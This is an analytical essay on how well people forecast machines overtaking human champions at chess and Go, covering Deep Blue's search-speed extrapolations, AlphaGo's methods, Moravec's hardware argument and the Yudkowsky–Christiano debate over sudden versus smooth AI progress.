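Hsu and colleagues published a more careful extrapolation two years before Deep Blue won. They started from Deep Thought's 350-point deficit against Kasparov in 1989 and added 200 points for the advantage he might have gained by studying all of the machine's games before their match. At about 200 points a ply, closing the 550-point gap would require three more plies. Each extra ply requires six times the speed, so three require 216 times Deep Thought's 700,000 positions a second, which is 151 million. They concluded that a machine would have to search at least 150 million positions a second to equal Kasparov.

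Deep Blue narrowly beat Kasparov in 1997 while searching 200 million positions per second. The 1996 version, which ran at half that speed, had lost to him. The forecast of the search speed needed to win was very accurate.

The forecast succeeded partly because it included 200 points for Kasparov's preparation, which was a judgement. Without those points, the deficit is 350 points, or 1.75 plies, and the required speed falls by a factor of nine, to 16 million positions a second. The same paper also suggested that a single card of eight chips, with a combined speed of 24 to 40 million positions a second, could conceivably equal an unprepared Kasparov. It described plans for a final machine with an effective speed of about a billion positions a second, five times the speed eventually needed.

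Knowing the required speed doesn't tell a forecaster when machines will reach it. Between 1980 and 1997, the speed of the leading machines doubled about every 20 months. If a forecaster in 1980 had known this and used the rule of 100 points a doubling, she would have predicted Deep Blue's level of play for around 1991. The slower rate of 63 points moves the date to 1997, by construction. Much of the growth in speed also came from spending. Belle cost $17,000, while Deep Blue was a supercomputer whose builders had IBM's backing. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, IBM became interested because two university machines had beaten respected grandmasters. Nobody in 1980 could have predicted that interest from a trend curve.

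### The record of guesses

Most people who predicted when a computer would beat the world chess champion used simpler methods. In 1957, Simon and Newell predicted that it would happen within ten years, but it took forty. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an exchange of emails, Simon still called the 1957 predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons.

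In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish International Master, bet the computer scientist John McCarthy £500 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Donald Michie, another AI researcher, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Levy won the bet in August 1978, when he played the deciding match against a program rated about 1850. American masters are rated at least 2200, so even the weakest master would have expected to concede less than 12% of the points to it.

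Levy changed his mind about whether a computer would ever become world champion. Around 1973 he wrote that an electronic world champion belonged only in science fiction (reprinted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*), but by 1979 he was sure there would eventually be one. In 1984 he predicted that a program would beat a grandmaster in a tournament game within ten years, and one did in 1988.

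In 1986, Levy plotted chess programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985 and extended the line, which reached the world champion's level in 1994. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an online discussion among chess enthusiasts, reports that result from a book by Levy and Newborn, along with a survey of 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 world computer championship. In the survey, Levy predicted 2014, twenty years later than his trend line.

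The table also includes three other guesses. The Star Tribune quoted Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, apparently in the early 1980s. Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery made his prediction in Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil published his the same year.

| Forecaster | Made in | Date for beating the champion | Compared with 1997 |
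|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | by 1967 | 30 years early |
| Berliner | early 1980s | about 1990 | 7 years early |
| Levy's trend line | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Survey of 43, median | 1989 | about 2000 | 3 years late |
| Survey of 43, mean | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Levy | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Adams | 1990 | by 1994 | 3 years early |
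| Kurzweil | 1990 | by 1998 | correct |
| Hyatt | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

The survey's mean leaves out anyone who answered "never", so it makes the group look more optimistic than it was. The median is Whitley's reading of the published list.

Levy's trend line did well for such a simple method, and its success wasn't due to the years he picked. His 1984 article gives ratings of about 1600 for the best programs in 1974 and 2203 for Belle in 1983. A line through those two points rises 66 points a year and reaches 2850 in the middle of 1993. Drawing either line required no knowledge of how the programs worked, but both gave dates that were too early because progress slowed to about 47 points a year after Belle.

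Experts who reasoned from the programs' weaknesses made worse forecasts. In the early 1980s, Hyatt correctly thought a computer would probably beat the champion within 20 years. In the 1989 survey he said 2000, and by 1993, after years of work on the problem, he had moved his estimate to 2010–2020. He had been puzzling over isolated passed pawns, which have no neighbouring pawns to defend them and no enemy pawns in their way. Such a pawn can win or lose the game. Hyatt could usually tell which, but his program could not search far enough ahead to find out. He was right about this weakness but wrong to assume that a machine would have to overcome it before it could beat Kasparov.

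Grandmasters tended to make a similar mistake, with less technical detail. Edmar Mednis told the Star Tribune that computers would never challenge the best players, because good chess needs insight into intangibles. According to the web page *Gary K.Kasparov*, Kasparov said in January 1988 that there was "no way" a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen ten months later. As late as 1997, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan expected Kasparov to beat Deep Blue easily, as he wrote in *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (Simon and Seirawan, 1997).

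The points-per-ply rule was also useful for rejecting forecasts. In the 1993 discussion, one participant suggested that a home computer with a 100 MHz Pentium chip might beat Kasparov. Rich Title replied that the chip was perhaps four times as fast as its predecessor, which would add less than one ply of search and so less than 200 points. A program rated 2400 would reach 2600 at best, which was not enough for the software of the day to beat Kasparov.

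After the match, Levy (1997) compared two decades of guesses with two extrapolations, one from positions per second and the other from the yearly improvement in playing strength. He used the results to ask whether Deep Blue was really stronger than Kasparov, but concluded only that it was among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

### Separating speed from software

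Later programs run on ordinary computers, so anyone can repeat Thompson's experiment with many more games and a much wider range of speeds. One test used Houdini 3, a leading program of the early 2010s. In each match, one copy of the program examined twice as many positions per move as the other.

| Positions per move | Gain from the doubling |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 280 |
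| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 |
| 1 million to 2 million | 93 |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 |

The gain shrinks at every doubling, including the two that the table leaves out. Perfect play limits how strong a program can get, and two strong versions of one program also draw more of their games than two weak versions do. The gain shrinks gradually, so someone who looked at only a few doublings could easily take it for a constant.

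That mistake would have been expensive. The first four doublings gained 257 points each on average. Extended over the next seven, that rate predicts a further 1,799 points, and the real figure was 892. A forecaster who had noticed the shrinkage could have done much better. Over the first four doublings each gain was about 88% of the one before. Continuing to multiply by 0.88 gives 910 points for the next seven, an error of 2%. (It's easy to pick the right curve after seeing the answer, of course, but the decline was already visible in the first four numbers.)

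A test of Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, showed the same general pattern. Chess programmers commonly assume that doubling the speed is worth about 70 points. In the test, the gain was very large at very low speeds but only 14 points at the highest speed. The 14-point figure rests on only 100 games, so the true gain could plausibly be zero or 30.

The experimenter then worked out which old home computers could have run Stockfish 8 at each speed. On a typical PC from 1997, its estimated rating was about 3000, well above Deep Blue's. On a 486 processor sold in 1994, its estimated rating matched Kasparov's. A comparable chip, the 75 MHz Pentium, runs Stockfish 8 at about 6,200 positions a second, while Deep Blue searched about 30,000 times as many. These ratings come from a long chain of games between copies of one program, so errors accumulate, and a repeat of the test in 2021 gave somewhat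 different numbers. But even an error of 200 points would leave Stockfish 8 on the 1997 PC level with Kasparov.

Matches against people support the conclusion. In November 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on a personal computer that examined 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. It still searched an average of 17 or 18 plies deep, according to Fandom's *Deep Blue*. Better pruning had greatly reduced the computation needed for each ply. If Deep Fritz was as strong as Deep Blue, nine years of better programming had made up for at least 4.6 doublings of speed. Kramnik thought an earlier version was already that strong. When he went through Deep Blue's 1997 games with Fritz on a laptop, he was shocked to find Fritz playing better.

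By then, the ply was no longer a reliable unit for measuring progress. *Deep Blue (chess computer)* cites Levy and Newborn's estimate that one more ply adds 50 to 70 rating points, compared with Thompson's figure of 200. A forecaster who applied the old value per ply to the new search depth would have overestimated Deep Fritz's rating by many hundreds of points.

The shares of progress credited to hardware and software depend on the order in which one adds them. Selective search worked badly on the slow machines of the 1970s and well on fast ones, so it adds little if counted before the faster hardware and much more if counted after it. Programmers also need fast computers to test their ideas over thousands of games, so the fact that Stockfish 8 can run on a chip from 1994 doesn't mean anyone could have written it then.

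The speed that first achieved a result was therefore a poor guide to the speed needed later. In 1999 Hsu suggested that a redesigned chip searching 30 million positions a second might let a desktop computer defeat the world champion. Deep Fritz beat the champion with about a quarter of that speed and no special chip. The same problem affects estimates that use chess to work out how much hardware would equal a human brain, such as those of the roboticist Hans Moravec. This is because the hardware needed to match a champion kept falling while the champions stayed about as good as before.

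## Checking whether the mechanism will change: computer Go

Extra speed brought chess programs to championship level. But from about 2000 to 2006, Go programs could not make effective use of increasingly fast processors, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Go programs overtook the best human players only after their mechanism had changed twice, so anyone forecasting computer Go had to allow for methods that nobody had yet made work.

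### Why chess search failed

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Amateurs rise through kyu grades and then dan grades, and professionals have a separate dan scale that ends at 9. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap, and each stone makes up for roughly one amateur grade.

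Go has an average of 200 or more legal moves per turn, nearly ten times as many as chess, according to *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) by Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips. Even with alpha-beta pruning, the work of searching 12 plies ahead grows with the sixth power of the number of legal moves per turn, so ten times as many moves require a million times as much work.

Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto considered evaluation the bigger problem in *Go-bot, go* (2014). A chess program can get a usable evaluation of a position by adding up the values of the pieces. In Go, a stone is worth counting only if the opponent can't capture it, and finding that out takes a separate search. Hsu estimated that working out whether one group of stones can be captured could mean examining between 1,000 and a million positions. A typical game has more than ten such groups on the board at once,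 and whether one survives can affect whether its neighbours do. A faster machine could look further ahead, but it had no reliable way to evaluate the positions it reached.

### Random games, then neural networks

In 2006 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, introduced *Monte Carlo tree search*, which needs no evaluation function. To evaluate a position, the program plays random legal moves for both sides from that position until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. It repeats this many times. If random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time and those after move B only 54%, the program rates A higher.

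The program keeps a tree of positions and repeats four steps. It follows the tree down to a position at its edge, plays a random game from there, adds the result to the record of every position on the path, and attaches a new position to the tree. On the way down, it mostly follows moves that have done well, but it also tries moves that have been played in few games. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most wins. A move that won 65,000 of 100,000 random games is a safer choice than one that won 7 of 10, even though 65% is a lower rate than 70%.

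More processors meant more random games, so hardware mattered again. GNU Go, which used the older methods, was rated 431 on the scale that AlphaGo's developers later used, and the 2015 version of Crazy Stone was rated 1929. By 2014 Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional who gave it a four-stone handicap. But Schaeffer and colleagues noted that progress had slowed over the previous few years.

Neural networks brought the next change. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that added two kinds of network to the tree search. One kind, the *policy network*, proposes moves. It learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs, and 57% of the time it picked the move the human had played, compared with 44% for the best network from any other group. A copy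 then played against earlier versions of itself and shifted towards moves that won.

A *value network* judges positions by predicting who will win. When the researchers trained it on whole human games, it memorised the results and did badly on new positions. They solved this by generating 30 million self-play games and training it on one position from each.

During the search, each move gets a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability that the policy network gave the move and N is how often the search has already tried it. For a move with P = 0.4, this value starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.04 after nine tries, so the search tries promising moves first and then spreads out. When the search reaches a new position, it averages the value network's prediction with the result of one quick game played to the end. Both are on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain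 win, so a prediction of +0.2 and a win in the quick game give the position a score of 0.6.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, by 5 games to 0. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, so positions per second, the best input for forecasting chess, had become almost irrelevant.

### The forecasts and their bases

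Hsu predicted in 2007 that a Go machine of world-champion strength could be built within ten years, using the same brute-force search as Deep Blue. He expected better pruning to offset the larger number of moves, so that a machine no faster than Deep Blue could search 12 plies in Go. But evaluating each position could require searching up to a million more, so he wanted a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He thought this was feasible because a single modern chip could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, 480 such chips working together would give another factor of 100, and ten years of progress in chip-making would give a further factor of 100.

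Judged by date alone, Hsu's forecast was right. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. That was five months before Hsu's ten years were up, so his forecast came true even on the stricter reading of "champion".

Hsu's argument was much less accurate than his timing. He had asked for a million times more positions than Deep Blue searched, but AlphaGo needed thousands of times fewer, so he overestimated the necessary search by a factor of at least a billion. His gut feeling was that a trillion positions a second might be enough, and even that was too high by a factor of millions. Nobody built his machine, so we still don't know whether brute force would have worked. His article would have helped a company predict when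 a champion-level Go program would arrive, but a company that relied on it to design chips would have wasted its money.

Hsu still deserves some credit for a more general claim. Critics of Deep Blue had predicted that no Go program would ever challenge the best players. Hsu answered that the obstacles were engineering problems that a decade of effort could overcome. He was right, and his claim didn't depend on which method succeeded.

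Most of the other forecasts come from *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay that the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage published in March 2016, the day before the match with Lee began. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in the programs' strength and found that they would pass the best humans in four years. Coulom told *Wired* in 2014 that this would take another decade or more. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five years at most.

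Schaeffer and colleagues, who included two developers of the Go program Fuego, believed that programs would "eventually" match human grandmasters by adding a little Go knowledge to random games, but they gave no date. They also wrote that learning by self-play had not proved effective for programs meant to play any game from its rules alone. Fifteen months later, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui with networks trained partly by self-play.

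| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | 2007 | champion level by 2017 | search speed | right date, wrong method |
| Yamashita | 2011 | better than humans by 2015 | trend line | about one year early |
| Coulom | 2014 | 2024 or later | judgement of a Go programmer | at least eight years late |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 2014 | grandmaster level "eventually" | random games plus some knowledge | too vague to score |
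| Bowling | 2015 | by 2020 at the latest | judgement of a games researcher | correct |

The programmer who introduced the current mechanism made the least accurate forecast. That is only one case, and Brundage collected these forecasts after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, partly to show that the result was less surprising than people thought. He might have missed or forgotten other wrong guesses. Yamashita's trend line also looks better in hindsight than it would have in 2015. Progress on KGS, an online Go server, slowed after he drew it, and Brundage thought updating the line would probably have changed Yamashita's predicted date.

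The data behind any such line were also weak. David Fotland, who wrote an earlier champion program, warned that programs' ratings from before they played on KGS were unreliable, because programs rarely entered tournaments against people.

### The dispute over whether AlphaGo broke the trend

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, concluded in January 2016 that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He took the figure from Silver and colleagues, who had written that people previously thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. They were describing opinion rather than a trend, and they cited three works for it, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. A forecast of "at least a decade" made in 2000 or 2002 was correct, so only the 2014 work supports the idea that AlphaGo came ten years early.

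AlphaGo arrived roughly when expected from Yamashita's line, but it was a large jump over the other programs of 2015. Single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against them, and the larger version that played Fan Hui had a rating of 3,140, 1,211 points above Crazy Stone.

Brundage argued that much of this jump came from resources. AlphaGo ran on both ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs), which suit neural networks because they carry out many calculations in parallel. Crazy Stone used 32 CPUs and no GPUs. Silver and colleagues had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, with two seconds per move.

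| CPUs | GPUs | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2937 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

With 48 CPUs and one GPU, AlphaGo was only 252 points above Crazy Stone, or about one amateur grade. Brundage suspected that the latest version of Zen, another leading program, might have been just as good. With 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, more than any earlier Go program had used, the same software gained 987 points from the extra hardware alone and reached professional strength.

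The table also supports a good reply to him. More than half of those 987 points came from adding a second GPU. A machine with 48 CPUs and two GPUs was already 809 points ahead of Crazy Stone, about two thirds of the largest version's lead. The single GPU may have been a bottleneck, since 40 parallel searches were waiting for it to evaluate positions. If so, the first row understates what the new method could do on modest hardware. Facebook's program, darkfmcts3, used up to 64 GPUs (though only 8 CPUs) and was still weaker than Crazy Stone on KGS.

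Silver and colleagues also removed parts of AlphaGo while keeping the machine the same, with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs.

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Tree search with quick games, no neural networks | 1457 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1517 |
| Tree search with policy and value networks, no quick games | 2177 |
| Tree search with quick games and policy network | 2416 |
| All parts together | 2890 |

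The networks added 1,433 points to the search. This somewhat exaggerates their value, because the version without them had less built-in Go knowledge than rival programs and was much weaker than Crazy Stone. The networks also needed the GPUs, since evaluating a network takes several orders of magnitude more calculation than applying the older rules of thumb. Asking what share of the gain came from hardware makes little sense, because the older programs had little use for GPUs and the networks would have been too slow without them.

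Brundage doesn't estimate how many rating points his other explanations account for. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two. The game developer Alex Champandard said that about a year before the result, a gathering of game AI experts had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go. Brundage also thought that much of AlphaGo's strength might come from its collection of human games, but DeepMind weakened that explanation in October 2017 by revealing a version that had learned only through self-play.

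His point about the rivals is stronger, because they were already adding neural networks. Facebook's program reached a solid 5 dan on KGS, two or three grades higher than a few months earlier. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly also because of neural networks. Computer-go.info equates the best professionals with amateur 9 dan, which would put Zen two grades below them.

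If the rivals had kept gaining two grades a year, one of them would have caught the champions around 2017. If the last grades had been much harder than the earlier ones, it might have taken until 2020. Brundage allowed that AlphaGo's reported performance was perhaps "a few years ahead of schedule", which fits the evidence better than a decade ahead. On that reading, the trend did break, but it had begun to change before DeepMind published anything about AlphaGo.

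The record of matches can't settle the question more precisely because it combines results from two-core laptops in November 2014 with results from AlphaGo's 1,202 CPUs a year later. Brundage recommended keeping separate records for small and large amounts of compute, and the distinction later mattered for one of his own forecasts. He had predicted that the best median score on a set of about 50 Atari video games, with a human tester's score as 100%, would be between 300% and 500% at the end of 2017. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) counted this as true because one system had reached 434%. That system used far more compute than earlier ones, and the best score he knew of with resources comparable to those of earlier systems was 223%.

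### Extending AlphaGo's hardware curve

Before the match with Lee, Brundage used the hardware results to forecast AlphaGo's strength. AlphaGo would have about five minutes a move in Seoul, compared with two seconds in the tests. He treated the extra time as extra hardware and extended the curve, which gave a rating of about 3500, roughly equal to Lee's.

The published ratings lead to a similar estimate. Going from 8 GPUs to 280 is 5.1 doublings and added 278 points, or 54 per doubling. The number of CPUs grew by a similar factor. Going from two seconds to five minutes is a 150-fold increase, or 7.2 doublings. At 54 points each, these would add 392 points, raising the rating from 3168 to 3560. Brundage warned that returns might fall at higher levels of play, as they do in chess.

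Lee expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or, on a bad day, 4–1, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, but AlphaGo won the match 4–1. His forecast was an excellent judgement of the program that had beaten Fan Hui. With ratings of 3500 for Lee and 3140 for that program, the Elo formula gives Lee an expected score of 89% per game, or 4.4 games out of five.

Lee had studied games from October 2015, and DeepMind had spent the following months improving the program. *AlphaGo tutorial slides* label the version in the scientific paper 13 and the one in Seoul 18. Because the program had changed, the match did not test Brundage's curve, and how an unchanged AlphaGo would have done with more thinking time is unknown. Even a 4–1 win by the unchanged program would have been weak evidence that the curve was too low, because a player facing an equally strong opponent would win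 five games 4–1 or better about 19% of the time.

Brundage still made a better forecast than Lee. He extended the curve to show that AlphaGo could be competitive without any new ideas, then considered what he knew about the developers. DeepMind had hired Fan Hui, and its chief executive seemed confident and had said that the team was improving every part of the program. Brundage concluded from this that AlphaGo had "a very good chance" of winning. He didn't give a probability, so we can't score his forecast properly.

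### Signs of a coming change

A paper with a new method is the earliest public sign that a mechanism may change, but it is unreliable on its own. Researchers were training neural networks to judge Go positions by 1994, and for years the results were weak even on small boards. A forecaster who predicted an earlier date after each paper would have raised false alarms for two decades.

The results were different in December 2014, when a network that Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey had trained on human games beat GNU Go in 86% of games without searching ahead, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. That month, ten months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, MIT Technology Review covered the result under a headline suggesting that neural networks would soon beat the best human players. Similar networks had also recently made large gains in recognising images and playing Atari games, so there was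 independent evidence that the method was improving.

The network was still a weak player. It won only 12% of its games against Fuego, which used Monte Carlo tree search, and would have seemed years behind if judged by its results alone. But it could recognise good moves at a glance, which tree search did badly, and the two methods could be combined, as Facebook's programmers and Zen's were already trying to do. In AlphaGo's ratings, the search without networks and the policy network without search were each more than 400 points below Crazy Stone, but together they were almost 500 points above it. When a new component works reasonably well alone, it is therefore useful to ask how well it would work inside the best existing system.

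A jump in resources is harder to see in time. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 was public, but computer-go.info could date heavy corporate spending on Go only to early 2016 "and probably earlier but privately". A forecaster outside these companies can make a conditional forecast, as Champandard's colleagues did when they said progress would speed up if a large company made the effort. She then has to estimate how likely a company is to do so.

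A slowdown in the old method gives programmers a reason to look for a new one, but it doesn't show when they will find it. Go programs stopped benefiting from faster processors around 2000, and Monte Carlo tree search arrived six years later. When progress with that method slowed too, neural networks followed within a few years.

Forecasters can also read too much into such signs. Brundage forecast AI progress during 2017 and gave a 70% chance to a program beating humans at Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult Atari game, and 60% to speech recognition being essentially solved. Neither happened. His Brier score was 0.22, little better than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50% every time. He found that he did best when he could extend a measured trend, and worse when he relied on a few optimistic experts or a vague sense that a subfield was "hot".

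A forecaster can use the signs without trusting them too much by making a separate forecast for each mechanism and weighting them. Suppose that in January 2015 she gave tree search without networks a 10% chance of beating the champion within five years, and a combination of networks and search a 70% chance if programmers could make it work. (The percentages are invented.) If she thought there was a 40% chance that they could, her forecast would be 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 34%. Later that year she would have seen Facebook's program gain two or three grades in a few months. If that raised the 40% to 80%, her forecast would rise to 58%, before DeepMind had announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui.

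## Using chess and Go as a guide to other systems

Chess and Go are the best-documented cases of machines overtaking human experts, so people often generalize from them to AI as a whole. How well this works depends on how closely a given system resembles the games.

### The width of the human range

Forecasters often assume that once an AI system matches a weak human performer, it will soon pass the best one. The history of the games supports the opposite argument:

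1. Chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner level to above the best human, and Go programs took more than 30.
2. Other skills have a similarly wide gap between beginners and champions, and machines will improve at a similar pace.
3. Therefore, machines will take decades to cross the human range in other skills.

The chess figure comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). It starts in 1957 with a program rated about 800 and ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and the best human rating was Kasparov's 2851. The starting point is poorly supported because it relies on a graph by Hans Moravec that gives no source for its early ratings. The end date is also debatable, since *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* has the program Shredder 9 passing human level by 2005. AI Impacts doesn't use Deep Blue's win in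 1997 because winning a match doesn't prove that a player has the higher rating. Counting from 1957, the crossing took between 40 and 49 years, depending on which end date is used.

For Go, AI Impacts could establish only that programs had passed beginner level by 1987. The 30 years to 2017 are therefore a minimum.

These uncertainties don't change the finding that both crossings took decades. The assumption about pace is much less secure, because the time depends on how fast the inputs grew. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, estimated that between 1956 and 1997 the number of move sequences chess machines could explore grew ten-million-fold. That is about 23 doublings, or one every 21 months. With a doubling every six months, the same growth would have taken about 12 years. (Programmers might not have kept up, so the crossing itself could have taken longer.)

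Chess and Go programs also moved through the range of expert human play at different speeds. Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in 1988, and eight and a half years passed before Deep Blue beat the world champion. AlphaGo went from beating Fan Hui to beating Ke Jie in only 19 months. Someone who knew that Go programs had spent decades below professional level could easily have expected them to take many years to get from that level to beating the best players.

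Other tasks have taken much less time. AI Impacts (2020) found that image classification went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years. That range is narrower than beginner to champion, so the comparison with chess isn't exact, but it shows that such progress doesn't always take decades.

Chess and Go give forecasters good reason to treat "human level" as a range and to specify which people a system will match. Forecasters can't infer from these games how many years another system will take to cross that range. The games also show that progress need not stop at the top of the range. By July 2020 the best chess program had a rating of 3558, 676 points above the highest rating any human had reached. If the two rating lists are comparable, the Elo formula gives that human an expected score of 2% against the program.

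### Moravec's hardware argument

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used chess to support an estimate of the computing power needed to match a person. He measured this power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

Hans Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It seems to process about ten images a second, each with a million points, and robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per point to do similar work. Matching the retina would therefore take about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 100 million MIPS.

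For Deep Blue, he multiplied its 200 million positions a second by 16,000, the number of instructions that chess programs on ordinary computers used per position. The result is about 3 million MIPS, which Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, gave as about 3% of human processing power. His argument then runs as follows:

1. Matching the whole brain takes about 100 million MIPS.
2. Deep Blue played at Kasparov's level with about 3% of that.
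3. Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of about 3%, since brains did not evolve for chess.
4. Therefore, chess supports the brain estimate, and machines will match people in more common skills as general-purpose computers grow more powerful.

Nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. If the brain's computing power were 10 million MIPS, Deep Blue's would have been about 30% of that, which also sounds plausible. At 10 billion MIPS the figure would be 0.03%, which would not be absurd for such an unnatural task. Chess could be strong evidence against Moravec's estimate only if Deep Blue had needed more computing power than he estimated for the entire brain.

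The 3% figure also depends on the software of 1997. Stockfish 8 needs only about 6,200 positions a second to play at roughly Kasparov's level. At 16,000 instructions per position, that is about 100 MIPS, which is one millionth of Moravec's figure for a human and corresponds to a housefly on his scale.

A comment on *Measuring hardware overhang* suggests that chess may be unusual because it is simple enough for programmers to have found nearly optimal methods. For other problems, perhaps today's computers could already do far more with better software. If so, a forecaster who waits for hardware to reach some threshold may be surprised by a new program that runs on existing machines.

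Moravec had better evidence in the history of research budgets. He reported that the typical AI program ran on about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because researchers moved to cheaper machines as computers improved. Chess was the main visible exception, since computer companies lent programmers their fastest machines for publicity, and chess programs advanced steadily while much of AI seemed stuck. When ordinary AI programs got more computing power in the 1990s, machines began to read text and recognise speech. This is reasonable evidence that hardware had limited AI, but chess also had a method that could use the extra speed, and Go had no such method until 2006.

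Even if 100 million MIPS were the right threshold, predicting when computers would reach it would require knowing which computers matter. In an exchange about the paper (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer or on the fastest one available to any researcher. By Moravec's figures, the largest supercomputers would pass the threshold by about 2008 and home computers shortly before 2030. He preferred the later date because he thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person. Companies have since spent far more than that on single AI systems.

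Moravec also predicted the order in which computers would match human skills. He imagined those skills as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction among the peaks. But no AI won gold at the leading school mathematics contest until 28 years after Deep Blue's win, and by then language models had been holding fluent conversations for several years. Conversation is only part of social interaction, but this still counts against his predicted order. Moravec became more cautious about what chess showed. His *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) included Deep Blue among a few "isolated soundings" and called computers "shallow bowls".

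### Smooth or sudden progress

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano debated whether powerful AI would arrive with much warning. AlphaGo was one of their main examples.

Yudkowsky's argument was roughly this:

1. AlphaGo added little to earlier AI technology, yet it played far better than earlier programs.
2. More general AI could also depend on small additions that have large effects.
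3. Therefore, capabilities can jump even when the technology behind them has developed gradually.

Christiano drew a different conclusion:

1. Jumps mostly happen where few people are working, and Go had attracted little investment before DeepMind.
2. AI as a whole is becoming a large industry whose companies compete to find every improvement.
3. Therefore, important capabilities will mostly improve steadily, and weaker versions will come first.

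They disagreed less than one might expect about the size of the jump. Christiano estimated that DeepMind's later self-taught program was 3,200 rating points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He first deducted a few years for extra hardware and inflated ratings, but settled on about ten years ahead, roughly double his initial estimate. He kept his conclusion anyway, because he still thought a neglected board game was a bad model for a crowded industry.

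The main question is therefore whether advanced AI will be more like computer Go before 2015 or an established industry such as chip-making. More data about Go can't settle that. A forecaster can at least check how many groups are working on a capability and how much they spend, since Christiano's argument doesn't imply that progress will be smooth in neglected areas.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a nearer event on which they disagreed and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. It has six problems, and a gold medal usually requires solving about five. Christiano first gave an AI less than a 4% chance of winning gold by the end of 2025, then raised this to 8% after finding in past papers that four problems were sometimes enough. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, about double the Metaculus forecast at the time. Christiano's *IMO challenge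 bet with Eliezer* records both figures and specifies that the AI had to exist before the contest and work under its time limits. He also gave an AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, scoring 35 out of 42, enough for gold. The contest's coordinators graded its answers. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) reports the same score for an experimental OpenAI model, whose answers three former medallists graded. Both systems failed on the last problem.

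The early discussion left the terms somewhat unclear. Christiano apparently explained in a comment on the prediction market question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that "by the end of 2025" dated from before he looked at the problems, and that his 8% was for an AI built before the contest. The market eventually resolved to yes, and a reader of his post reported that he had confirmed it.

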